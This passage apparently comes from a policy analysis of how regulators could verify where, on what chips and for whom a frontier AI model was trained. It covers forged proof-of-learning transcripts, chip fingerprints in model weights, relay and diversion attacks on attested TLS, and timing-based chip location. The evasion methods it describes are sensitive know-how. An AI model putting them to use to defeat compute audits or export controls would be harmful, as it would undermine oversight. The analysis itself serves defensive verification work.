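Repeating intervals also takes fairly little compute. Suppose the company saved 1,000 intervals and the regulator repeated 20 chosen at random. That is 2% of the run, or 1.6×10²³ operations, which 100 accelerators of the same type could do in under 19 days. As when an inspector samples devices for tampering, the odds depend on how many are bad. The regulator would have a 99% chance of picking at least one invented interval if the company had made up a fifth of them, but only a 2% chance if it had made up one.

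But checking an invented interval helps only if the re-run exposes it, and in proof-of-learning it may not. In 2022 Zhang and colleagues showed that someone with only the finished model could construct a false training transcript using less computing than honest training. The intervals the verifier repeated came out within the tolerance, so the verifier would have accepted the transcript. The next year a group that included several of the original proponents published further forgeries in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*. They argued that nobody could prove such a scheme secure without a better theory of how neural networks learn.

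Two proposals from 2023 tried to fix the idea, or at least to support it with other evidence. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposed that firmware on AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory, in a form that inspectors could retrieve later. The company would then have to produce a transcript that accounted for every snapshot. The snapshots would provide a link to particular chips that a transcript alone lacks, but the scheme would require new firmware and a register of where the chips are.

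Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud then introduced proof-of-training-data, which relies on the fact that a model predicts a piece of text unusually well for a short time after training on it. A verifier can test each saved version of the model on the data it was supposedly trained on last, and if the advantage is missing, the transcript is probably false. They also had the developer commit in advance to a random seed, the number from which a computer generates its other random numbers, so that the developer could not choose convenient ones later. Their checks caught all the forgeries then known from the proof-of-learning literature. The test is less able to catch data that the developer used but did not declare, since the verifier does not know which text to try.

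Guo and colleagues dismiss all of these methods because they either cost too much or can be subverted. That is fair when a transcript is the only evidence, but it seems too harsh when the verifier also receives hashes during the run, since the known forgeries start from a finished model and work out a history for it. A company that must send the regulator a hash of the weights every few hours has to commit to each part of the history before it knows the final weights. It could still cheat by finishing model M in secret before the declared run began, but it would have to do the real training somewhere else, which is harder to hide than a forged file.

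An obvious check would be to re-run a sample of the training intervals in the neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues propose, where the company would not have to show its methods to anybody. The check would still depend on hashes from the company's own site.

### Inferring the chip from the finished weights

The methods above all need the developer to keep records. In November 2026 Unemployment Labs, a nonprofit led by former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, published *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, an analysis that used only models anyone can download. It covers six models that four Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group, had released since April. Exports of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips to China require an American licence, and none has been reported.

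The method depends on how the developer fills the model's weights before training, using random-looking numbers that a generator computes from a seed. The accelerator splits this work among thousands of threads that run in parallel, each producing its own sequence of numbers. It fills the weights with one number from each thread in turn, so the number of threads determines where each number goes. In simplified form, and counting from zero, a chip with 270,336 threads fills position 300,000 with the second number from thread 29,664, while a chip with 303,104 threads fills it with the first number from thread 300,000.

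According to *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* (Owen, 2026), a large enough job uses 2,048 threads for each of the chip's processor cores, so chips with different numbers of cores leave different patterns.

| NVIDIA chips | Cores | Threads | Matching models from the four companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM, H200, H800 (Hopper) | 132 | 270,336 | DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and K2.5, MiniMax-M2.7, Ling-3.0-flash |
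| B200, B300 (Blackwell) | 148 | 303,104 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, MiniMax-M3 |
| GB200, GB300 (Blackwell) | 152 | 311,296 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K3 and K3.1-Pro, Ling-3.1-flash |

Training overwrites most of the starting values. A few survive almost unchanged, such as those for words that never appeared in the training data, and the rest keep a faint statistical relationship to their starting values. The researchers searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout for the best match to these traces, then tested that match on weights they had kept out of the search. With that many attempts, chance alone should produce a match of about 8 sigma, a measure of how far a result stands out from random variation. The best match for each of the six models was between 49 and 1,385 sigma. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, the researchers also reproduced the pattern on real Blackwell chips.

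In a test on 24 models whose developers had said what hardware they used, the method gave the right answer every time. This is a good result, but the sample is small. If the cases were independent, 24 correct answers would be compatible with a true error rate of up to 12%, at 95% confidence. These developers also had no reason to disguise their hardware.

The one known alternative to Blackwell is AMD's MI300X accelerator, which the US also restricts. It can produce the same layouts if configured to use only 148 or 152 of its processing units. NVIDIA and AMD chips give slightly different results for one calculation, and Owen reports that of 377 values where they differ, DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched NVIDIA in 363 and AMD in none. The test was inconclusive for the other five models, but Unemployment Labs considers AMD very unlikely for them because a company would have had to configure a whole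 cluster in this unusual way.

A more serious limit is that the pattern comes from the machine that created the starting weights, and a developer could create the weights on one system and train the model on another. Unemployment Labs says its evidence supports the inference that Blackwell chips did the training but does not prove it. Press coverage was a little less precise. The Ukrainian news report *Заборонені чіпи Nvidia стоять за найпотужнішими моделями штучного інтелекту в Китаї* (Сизов, 2026) begins by describing models trained on restricted chips, and only later adds that the training may not have used NVIDIA chips throughout and that the chips may have been outside China.

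The group also estimated how many chips each run needed, but these figures are much less certain. For Kimi K3 the best estimate is 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwell chips, within a range of 1,000 to 8,000. The same calculation for DeepSeek-V3 gave 2,000 to 2,500, and DeepSeek had disclosed using 2,048.

American officials had made similar accusations months earlier without publishing technical evidence. In February a senior official said that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwell chips and would probably remove the technical signs, according to ARY News' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*. DeepSeek did not respond to requests for comment then, and NVIDIA declined to comment. If DeepSeek did try to remove the signs, it missed this one. Now that the method is public, other developers may remove this trace too, so the lack of a Blackwell pattern will be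 weaker evidence that a model was trained on other chips for future models than for past ones.

#### A type of chip, and no organisation

The pattern does not contain a serial number, an owner or a location. NVIDIA's Nemotron-3 Ultra has the same 152-core pattern as Kimi K3, so a shared pattern does not show that the same company made both models. The Kimi K3 weights can be linked to Moonshot only because Moonshot published them.

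The chips' owner is just as uncertain. Ferreira (2026) reports in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* that, according to the US government, Moonshot both bought Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign clouds. Chips of the same model would leave the same pattern whether Moonshot owned or rented them.

For the regulator auditing model M, the analysis is a useful cross-check because it does not rely on any key inside a chip. If the company's reports list 10,000 H100s and the weights match Blackwell, the company would need to explain the mismatch. If the weights match Hopper, that is consistent with the declaration, but the same result would fit any of the many companies that own H100s, H200s or H800s. The regulator would need the weights, which a company that sells only online access will not want to release. The search could run at a neutral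 site that reports only the chip type.

### Copies, fine-tuned models and distillation

If the regulator has a record signed with a trustworthy key, and the hash of the company's file equals H_final, it knows that the recorded run produced this file. It does not yet know who trained the model, because the model may also have been trained in earlier runs.

A stolen copy of model M running in another country would still match the company's training record, because the record describes the model and not its holder. Quantizing the model, or changing one weight out of billions, gives an unrelated hash even though the model behaves almost exactly as before. A matching hash is therefore strong evidence that a file came from a run, but a mismatch is only weak evidence against it. A developer who converts the file can run the conversion inside a TEE too, which produces a record with the old hash as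 input and the new one as output.

Fine-tuning is the more important case. Developers routinely take a finished model and train it further, often with a tiny fraction of the original computing. Suppose another firm downloads model M, fine-tunes it with 10²³ operations, and submits a complete and accurate record of that run. The record covers only a little over 1% of the computing that went into the fine-tuned model.

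The company could do the same with its own earlier work. If it had first trained a model with 6×10²⁴ operations, and the declared run of 8×10²⁴ continued from that model, the total would be 1.4×10²⁵, well over the EU threshold. Under the AI Act's recitals, the total is cumulative and includes computing used before deployment for pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. The declaration would therefore be misleading even though every signature on the declared run was valid.

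A record needs to include the hash of the starting weights, H_start, because without it the regulator cannot tell a fresh model from a continued one. If the declared run continued from an older model, H_start is the hash of that model, and the regulator can demand the record of the run that made it. The regulator can repeat this, run by run, until it reaches untrained weights. If the company says the run started from scratch, it can reveal the seed. The regulator can then generate the starting weights on the same type of chip and check whether their hash matches H_start. The chip type matters for the same reason that DePue's method works.

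Weights can also show a model's ancestry when there are no records. Unemployment Labs found that Kimi K3.1-Pro starts from the same seed as K3, and suggests that it may be K3 with more training on top. The shared seed is suggestive but not conclusive, because engineers often reuse the same seed. Kimi K2.7-Code, which Moonshot released six weeks before K3, is built on weights from the Hopper period but contains a small part that matches Blackwell, so there is no single answer to which chip trained it.

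Identifying the organisation that trained a model can be just as awkward. In January 2025 DeepSeek released several small models that it had made by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen models and Meta's Llama models on answers from its own larger model, R1. Alibaba or Meta did most of the computing, but DeepSeek added the reasoning ability that made people want the models. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a firm that modifies a model generally becomes its provider in law if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute, which for model M would be about 2.7×10²⁴ operations. The rule is workable, but the regulator needs the compute figures for both runs to apply it.

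R1's role in those small models is an example of distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Distillation hides the older model more thoroughly than fine-tuning does. The new model can start from random weights, so the regulator would trace H_start back to a seed and find no earlier run, even if most of the new model's abilities came from the older one. The older model contributes only through the training data, and a hash of that data does not reveal who or what wrote it.

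A developer that generated the data itself could document this. Duddu and colleagues propose signed records that tie each answer to the model and question that produced it, and Chantasantitam and colleagues extend this to chat sessions. The hashes of those answers could then be matched to the training data. But a company that collected the answers by questioning a rival's online service would have no such records unless the rival supplied them, and it could declare the file as text written by its own staff.

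## Checking where the machine is and which organisation runs it

A full record of the run, signed by the company's training program with keys that nobody had stolen, would look almost the same if the 1,250 servers had been in another country or another organisation's data centre. Only the chip identifiers would differ, and those help only a regulator who already knows where each chip is. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a general gap in attestation, which certifies what code is running but not where.

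The declaration's claims that the machines stood at the company's site and that the company was the host both fall into this gap. Researchers have studied the problem most closely for ordinary internet connections, where a client trying to reach one particular server may instead reach another that runs the right software.

### Attested connections that lose the server's name

When a customer's browser connects to a bank, it uses TLS, the protocol that secures most web traffic. TLS encrypts the connection and checks who is at the other end. A certificate authority, which browsers trust for this purpose, has signed a certificate linking the bank's domain name to a long-term public key. The server then proves that it holds the matching private key.

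A client of a confidential virtual machine also wants to know what software is running, so engineers have designed versions of TLS that carry an attestation report, known as attested TLS. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, analysed two of them, Intel's RA-TLS and a proposal then before the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). Both send the report in place of the certificate. The server creates a temporary key pair for the connection, and the report contains the temporary public key. The signatures in the two schemes therefore cover different things:

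- Ordinary TLS: the certificate authority signs (name, long-term key).
- Attested TLS: the chip signs (measurement, temporary key).

The name has disappeared, and with it the check on who runs the server.

The team modelled both protocols in ProVerif, a protocol-checking program like Tamarin. The model trusts only the processor and the virtual machine, and assumes the cloud provider is hostile. For simplicity, it treats the client and the verifier as one party. Sardar, who explained the work to the IETF's TLS working group in February 2025, noted that with this simplification the model finds only some of the possible attacks.

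The first attack works even if attestation is perfect. An attacker who controls the network can redirect the client to any machine in the world that runs the same software in a TEE. Sardar's example is a customer of Deutsche Bank, who would learn that the machine is in the expected state but not that it belongs to the bank.

The second attack needs one attestation key, stolen from any machine, whose certificate the maker has not revoked. With that key, a thief can impersonate any server that relies on attested TLS by signing whatever measurement the client expects, and can then read what the client sends.

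Sardar advises adding attestation to ordinary authentication instead of replacing it. The server would then need the key that belongs to its name, which stops the first attack. The second attack gets harder because the attacker has to break into that specific machine. But the TLS message that proves possession of a key can cover only one key, so the fix requires changing the protocol. It is also unclear who should give a virtual machine its long-term identity, and why clients should trust whoever does.

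The combined scheme would protect the bank's customer but would do much less for the regulator. Suppose the regulator sends a daily challenge to each of the company's 1,250 servers during the run. The company owns the network at its site, so it can forward the challenges to machines elsewhere that run the same software. A certificate in the company's name doesn't prevent this, because the company holds the long-term key and can install it on any machine.

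The regulator's one defence is to check that the same 1,250 processors answer every day, which it can do because Intel's certificates contain an identifier unique to each processor. However, the company supplied the list of processors, so the check shows that the machines didn't change during the run but not that they were ever at the declared site.

### Relayed reports

Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, found that a version of attested TLS that already prevents redirection still permits relay attacks, in which an attacker presents a genuine machine's report as its own. The client checks a real, current report from one machine but sends its data to another.

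Three similar-sounding attacks need separate defences, which Sardar (2026), in *Guidelines for Security Considerations of RATS*, sets out. (RATS is the IETF's abbreviation for remote attestation procedures.)

| Attack | What the client accepts | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | An old report that no longer describes the machine | A saved report |
| Diversion | A connection to the wrong machine | Control of the network; a stolen attestation key if the wrong machine isn't running the expected software |
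| Relay | A genuine, current report from a different machine | The genuine machine's temporary connection key |

A nonce stops only the first of these, because in the other two the attacker can get the fresh number signed, either by a chip or with a stolen key.

The relay attack works because the vulnerable products send the report during the TLS handshake, before the connection is complete. The handshake is the opening exchange of messages from which the two sides work out a shared secret that encrypts everything afterwards. Designers have tried to tie the report to the connection by including a value from the handshake, such as the client's random number or the server's public key. Sardar and colleagues tested seven such values and combinations, and none tied the report securely to the data sent later.

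Their remedy is to finish the handshake first, then send a report that includes a value derived from the shared secret. Sardar knows of no attack on this arrangement, but a formal proof is still in progress.

The flaw has a number in the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities, CVE-2026-33697, and a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. The group reported it to the first vendor on 7 October 2025, and the catalogue entry appeared on 26 March 2026. The responses varied:

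| Product or design | Response |
|---|---|
| Cocos AI, a confidential computing platform | Published an advisory in March 2026 and two more, both rated critical, in August |
| Privasys, a maker of software for TEEs | Acknowledged the flaw in July and moved to reports sent after the handshake in September |
| The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group | Archived its implementation in July |
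| The IETF proposal | Its authors withdrew it in July |
| Contrast, from Edgeless Systems | Published an advisory in July; the finders still counted it as vulnerable in September |
| Meta's private AI service | The finders still counted it as vulnerable in September |

The last entry appears to be the WhatsApp service that Trail of Bits audited in early 2025, since SC Media UK's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* lists Private Processing among the affected systems. The audit came before the relay research. Sardar and colleagues say that even long reviews by security firms often omit formal analysis and so can miss problems of this kind.

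The group's claims about severity need some care. It concludes that attested TLS is among the weakest parts of confidential computing, comparing its score of 7.5 with 5.3 for an earlier memory attack and no score for TEE.fail. But TEE.fail has no score because Intel and AMD treat physical attacks as out of scope, so the missing score doesn't show that the attack is less severe. The group's count of related advisories also includes at least one whose title concerns a different fault, in how Contrast checks software images.

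The main disagreement is about how easily the temporary key could leak. Sakurai, a researcher at the Japanese company Acompany, argues that a well-built system would lose the key only through a physical attack, so a client who knows the machine is in a guarded building faces little risk. Sardar and colleagues reply in effect that keys can fail without a physical attack. For example, some AMD Zen 5 processors could return numbers that were not random enough while signalling success, and software that built keys from those numbers might produce guessable keys. They don't claim that this has broken any actual attested connection.

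Sakurai's reassurance doesn't apply to the regulator, because the company has physical access and may also have written the software that holds the key. The regulator should therefore rely on the signed report for anything important. For example, if the company's servers send hashes of the weights every few hours over an attested connection, a relay would let the company substitute its own hashes. If the program instead puts each hash in the report's 64 free bytes, the chip signs it and a relay can't change it.

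### Chips that hide their identity

Some attestation schemes deliberately prevent a verifier from recognising individual machines. If a chip signs everything with one recognisable key, anyone who collects the signatures can follow its owner from one service to the next. To avoid this, the Trusted Computing Group adopted direct anonymous attestation in the 2000s, which lets a chip prove that it belongs to a group of genuine chips without revealing which one it is. The Intel scheme that Foreshadow damaged was of the same type.

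Such schemes can also produce a pseudonym. The chip combines its secret with a name that the verifier chooses, so it always gives the same verifier the same pseudonym, but two verifiers cannot match their pseudonyms with each other. The regulator could then count 1,250 different processors. But it could not look up a pseudonym in anyone's list of machines, so it could not connect a processor to an owner or a building.

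Anonymity also hides which machine a stolen key came from, as with Foreshadow. Reports from current servers are not anonymous, which is bad for privacy but makes the remedies below possible.

### Who vouches for the machine

After the physical attacks of 2025, several designers concluded that a client should know who looks after a machine as well as what it runs, because a machine in a guarded data centre is much harder to tamper with. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes one design and compares it with rival designs. All of these designs add an organisation's signature to the chip maker's.

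AMD's version is the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key. AMD holds a separate secret for each registered cloud provider, and a provider can request a key derived from that secret for a particular machine. The machine then signs its reports with this key instead of the chip's own key, and AMD's certificate for the key names the provider. Sakurai finds nothing in AMD's documents suggesting that other organisations can register.

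Almost anyone who owns a machine can use Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements. The owner reads out the processor's identifier and signs a certificate that contains it. A verifier then compares that identifier with the one in Intel's certificate. The scheme works only for Intel's TEEs.

TEE Anchor applies the same idea to Intel, AMD and Arm processors. The organisation sets up its own certificate authority and signs each processor's identifier. If a machine leaves its care, the organisation can revoke the certificate without waiting for the chip maker. Sakurai's prototype added 5.2 milliseconds, or about a third, to the time needed to check an Intel TDX report. It added slightly more time for Intel's older SGX. The Arm tests used an emulator because no Arm server with the feature was on sale.

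Rezabek and colleagues use a second piece of hardware, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that records what a server loaded and signs the record. Cloud providers can also supply a virtual version. The cloud provider certifies the TPM, and the design checks that the TPM's records match those in the virtual machine's report, to ensure both come from the same server. They built the system on Intel servers in Google's cloud. AMD's reports lack the registers for later measurements that this check needs.

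The Proof of Cloud Alliance is a separate project, despite the similar name. Its members keep a public, append-only registry that links processor identifiers to physical locations. Sakurai describes the steps for adding a machine as costly. Members witness the machine in person, it can carry a tamper-evident radio tag, and a majority must vote in favour.

| Scheme | Who vouches | For what | Cost and limits |
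|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's cloud-provider key | AMD and a registered cloud provider | The report comes from that provider's machine | AMD only; provider must register |
| Intel's ownership endorsement | The machine's owner | It owns this processor | Intel only; one certificate per machine |
| Rezabek and colleagues' design | The cloud provider, through the TPM | The virtual machine runs on its hardware | About 300 to 550 milliseconds per TPM signature |
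| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several independent organisations | This processor is at this location | Visits and votes for every machine |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | It manages this processor | About 5 milliseconds per check |

The extra computing time hardly matters to the regulator. Checking 1,250 servers one after another would take TEE Anchor an extra 6.5 seconds, and even the slowest TPM signature would add only about 11 minutes. Making sure that the organisation's signature is true is harder, and the scheme that checks this most thoroughly takes the most work.

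Every scheme in the table depends on trusting someone's statement. Rezabek and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the data centre as a "disinterested, mutually trusted third party". That assumption suits a bank that rents servers, but not an audit of a model that Google trained in its own data centres. Sakurai's threat model similarly excludes an attacker with physical access to the machines that the organisation manages, and in the invented case that attacker is the organisation itself. If the company signed 1,250 certificates for its own servers, they would only repeat its declaration to the regulator.

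If the company rented its servers from an unrelated firm, that firm's endorsement would be real evidence of where the servers were and who ran them. The firm might still hesitate to expose a very large customer, so the regulator would have to ask how much of the firm's income depended on the company.

A better option is for the regulator to vouch for the machines, since TEE Anchor doesn't require the signing organisation to own them. Inspectors could visit the site once, collect a fresh report from every server, and sign each processor's identifier. A later report with a matching identifier would then come from a processor the inspectors had seen in that building, unless somebody had stolen the key of one of those 1,250 servers. A key stolen from any other server would not match. Intel's endorsements would work in much the same way.

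TEE Anchor covers only processors, but inspectors could list the accelerators too, since each NVIDIA report contains a unique identifier. The visit would prove where the machines were on one day. The regulator would need the seals, cameras and surprise visits that arms control relies on to show that the machines stayed there and that nobody opened them.

### How far away a chip can be

Physics offers some evidence about location that doesn't depend on anyone's word. No signal travels faster than light, so the time a chip takes to answer a message sets a limit on how far away it can be. If a server at a known place, called a landmark, sends a nonce and receives the signed reply after a time t, the chip is at most

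d = c × t / 2

away, where c is the speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond, and the division by two allows for the journey there and back.

Suppose an exporter says that a shipment of accelerators is in Kuala Lumpur, and a landmark in the city gets a reply from one of them in 6 milliseconds. That chip must be within 900 km of the landmark. It can't be in Shenzhen, where traders have openly sold restricted NVIDIA chips, because Shenzhen is about 2,500 km away and a reply from there would take at least 16.7 milliseconds. Light in optical fibre travels at about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so in practice the limit would be nearer 600 km, but a cautious verifier uses the larger figure.

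A quick reply to the challenge proves that the chip is near. A slow reply does not prove that it is far away, since the chip could be next door on a congested network. The owner can delay a reply but cannot speed it up, so relaying the challenge to a distant chip only makes the answer later.

If the chip needs 10 milliseconds to sign its reply and the verifier can't be certain of that figure, the limit on its possible distance grows by 1,500 km. A useful system needs either a very fast reply or a reliable lower bound on how long the chip takes.

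Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that satellite positioning signals don't reach inside data centres and are easy to fake. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Washington policy institute IAPS, argues that timing is much less precise than GPS but precise enough for export controls, where the main question is which country a chip is in. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes the same approach as a way to point regulators with few staff towards suspicious chips.

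The method relies on the accelerator's key, so anyone who extracted that key could answer from a machine beside the landmark. Nobody has publicly extracted an NVIDIA key, so this evidence is more reliable than the processor reports.

Timing helps the regulator less with the company's site. Even if a landmark next to the building received a reply in 2 milliseconds, the regulator would know only that the accelerator was within 300 km of the landmark, an area larger than the United Kingdom. Timing could show that the 10,000 accelerators were not on another continent, but not whether they were in the company's data centre or a competitor's in the next town.

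### CSET's comparison of the methods

The fullest assessment of these methods is CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise went through the results in an interview with Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*:

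- Physical inspections meet all four criteria.
- Mail-in inspections, video inspections and inventory software fall short on security, and some of them on verifiability or accuracy as well.
- Among the ways to locate a chip remotely, satellite positioning and inferring the place from nearby networks also fail.
- Timed replies, which CSET calls ping-based location verification, meet all four.

CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the two methods that passed. Physical inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies in any scenario. This makes sense because sending a message costs almost nothing once the system exists, while an inspector has to travel. But the comparison covers only the cost of finding diverted chips, and an inspector can also establish what happened to them.

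CSET calls the overall cost "feasible but non-trivial". IAPS had earlier estimated, as Transformer reported in 2025, that the firmware update might cost less than $1 million and that the system would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. AI Frontiers mentions a batch of more than 8,000 smuggled chips worth $300 million, or roughly $37,500 each. At that price, a year of servers at the upper estimate would cost about as much as 330 chips. A demonstration with H100 accelerators used servers that Google Cloud already rents out, which suggests that some of the landmark servers could come from existing data centres.

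CSET still warns that timed replies have "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention. One difficulty is that a smuggler can disconnect a chip from the internet, leaving no reply to time. A chip that fails to reply may have been smuggled, but it may also be broken, switched off, in storage, or in a secure facility with no outside connection. If two million controlled chips were abroad and 1% of them failed to reply on a given day, the system would flag 20,000 chips, nearly all of which had not been smuggled.

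This is why CSET wants inspections alongside the timing system. The replies are enough to clear most of the chips cheaply, and they help inspectors decide where to look among the rest. CSET expects modest benefits, with more leads for investigators and higher costs for smugglers trying to get around the checks. Nobody can say in advance how many smugglers that would deter.

CSET also recommends that one body keep track of where every chip should be, even after several resales, and report any that are elsewhere. It recommends that a separate, certified third party run the landmarks, so that nobody with an interest in the result operates them. In the audit of model M, this would mean that neither the company nor NVIDIA should own the landmark.

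### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress has been considering whether to make location checks compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster sponsored a matching bill in the House. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version 42 to 0, according to Legis1, a legislation tracker.

The bill would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism", but the Commerce Department could choose among several kinds, so the bill is looser than its reputation as a tracking law suggests. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections of facilities, attestations by companies and timed signals. An attestation here is only a company's own statement, so at its weakest the law would give regulators just another unsupported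 declaration.

Commerce would have one year from enactment to impose the requirement, up from 180 days in the original text. Within the same year, it would have to make rules requiring firms to report any signs of tampering and any chip whose location their mechanism fails to confirm. Commerce would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them, so if the bill became law in December 2026, they might not be compulsory until late 2030.

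*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticises these delays and the wording on inspections. The committee's text calls for "periodic" audits, and a company that knows when inspectors are coming can move things out before they arrive. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, is right about this. Nuclear inspectors make unannounced visits for the same reason. The bill would also allow but not require Commerce to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user. Such a record would be the nearest thing to the independent list of chips that the regulator in the invented case lacks.

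The Act is not yet law, but its prospects improved in the second half of 2026. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) reported that senators planned to attach the Act and two related bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, first publicly supported the chip measures on 3 December, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). House Republicans released the defence bill's text on 8 December. It would require businesses to track their chips, and the House could vote on it within days, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026).

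#### Whether the checks are feasible

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in a November interview with MIT Technology Review, which Newsroom America summarised, Foster recalled the reaction of NVIDIA's representatives in private technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond when the magazine asked about it.

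Foster sponsors the bill, so his account of an unrecorded conversation isn't neutral evidence, but it fits what is publicly known. NVIDIA's accelerators already contain the keys that a timed reply needs, researchers have demonstrated the method on the H100, and in December 2025 NVIDIA announced a monitoring tool that could indicate which country a customer's chips are in. It seems more or less settled that NVIDIA can locate its chips, though the industry can fairly call this "untested" for millions of chips whose owners don't want to cooperate.

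Other objections concern side effects. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that a compulsory location feature would give attackers something new to exploit. NVIDIA worries that foreign buyers will distrust chips that send information to the US government, and Chinese authorities have already questioned the security of its products. Supporters answer in CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* that the bill does not require kill switches or geofencing, which would disable a chip outside an approved area. Foster may have weakened that answer by telling MIT Technology Review that he plans a stricter bill for 2027, which would require the system to check an advanced GPU's licence before the GPU can connect. Foreign buyers could reasonably see little difference between this licence check and a kill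 switch.

Even if location checks worked perfectly, they would not show who is using a chip or for what purpose, according to *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* in Tech Policy Press. An accelerator in a Singapore data centre would give the same timed reply whether it was running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The defence bill is meant to address this separately by making Commerce require licences for remote access to AI chips.

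## Finding out who ordered the training

Once inspectors have signed the identifiers of all 1,250 processors, the regulator has decent evidence of where the servers are and who operates them. The declaration for model M also says that the company ordered the training run, decided on it and kept the result. If the company rented its servers, those claims would need separate evidence.

### One run, three operators

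Suppose instead that the host is a Norwegian firm, which owns the servers and runs them in its own data centre. The customer is an Irish company, which signs the rental contract, pays the bills and launches the virtual machines. The controller is a Brazilian laboratory, which wrote the training program, picked the data and receives the finished weights, but is not named in the rental contract. The Irish company then declares to the EU regulator that it trained model M on its own initiative.

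Every attestation report in the folder would be true. The chips are genuine, the measurements match the program the Irish company filed, the signed training record identifies the correct weights file, and timed replies show that the accelerators are in or near Norway. The "owner" field holds whatever label the Irish company chose. The reports would be the same if the Irish company had thought of the project itself.

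Only the paperwork would differ. The Norwegian firm's contract and invoices identify the Irish company. To connect that company to the Brazilian one, the regulator would need the agreement between them, records of the payments that covered the rent, or a log of who downloaded the weights.

The party that matters most legally is the hardest to identify. Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name, so renting out the servers does not make the Norwegian firm a provider.

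Confidential computing hides the customer's work from the host, so an honest Norwegian firm that wanted to help could not say what its customer had trained. It would still have its business records. Ansari lists chip-hours, accelerator types, power draw and network use among the data that providers already collect, largely for billing. These records show the size of a job and which account paid for it.

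### Renting the chips that China cannot buy

American export controls apply to chips that cross a border. A Chinese company that rents the same chips in Thailand or Malaysia breaks no American rule, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). In August 2026 the enforcement arm of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, began reviewing this practice. It is drawing up separate lists of countries where black markets move restricted chips into China and countries where Chinese firms use the chips remotely.

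The review followed the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3, the model whose weights carry a Blackwell pattern. A senior White House official accused Moonshot of obtaining NVIDIA's best hardware illegally and of using the same chips remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. Commerce had not coordinated the accusation.

If the alleged Thai data centre had submitted attestation reports and timed replies, they would have looked like those of any lawful rental. Moonshot's name would have appeared only in the host's customer records, and only if Moonshot had rented in its own name.

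### The companies around Megaspeed

Megaspeed International, a Singapore cloud company that began as an offshoot of a Chinese gaming business, is the best-documented case of how many parties can stand between a chip and its user. US authorities have been investigating since 2024 whether it diverted NVIDIA chips to China. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the Justice Department leads a criminal investigation. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed to the Entity List, its trade blacklist, so it now needs a licence for American goods and will probably not get one. The rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not state that any took place, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), which found no reports of criminal charges against the company.

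Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, saying its business is lawful and complies with US export controls (AsiaOne, *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting*, 2026).

In December, Reuters described internal Megaspeed records of about $13.3 billion in agreements from 2024 and 2025. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) carried its list of the largest. Together with company registers and statements by officials, they give this picture:

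| Role | Party | Record that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Designed the chips | NVIDIA | An attestation report would be enough |
| Sold many of the servers | Aivres, a Californian supplier with ownership links to the Chinese server maker Inspur | Megaspeed's purchase records |
| Owned the buildings | Data-centre firms such as YTL and Bridge | Leases and other agreements |
| Owned and ran the machines | Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary | Statements by Malaysia's trade ministry |
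| Ordered computing | Apex Enterprise Solutions, in Singapore | Service agreements, and a pledge of equipment |
| Owned the customer | Alibaba | Corporate records |
| Decided on the work and received the results | Not established | None in public |

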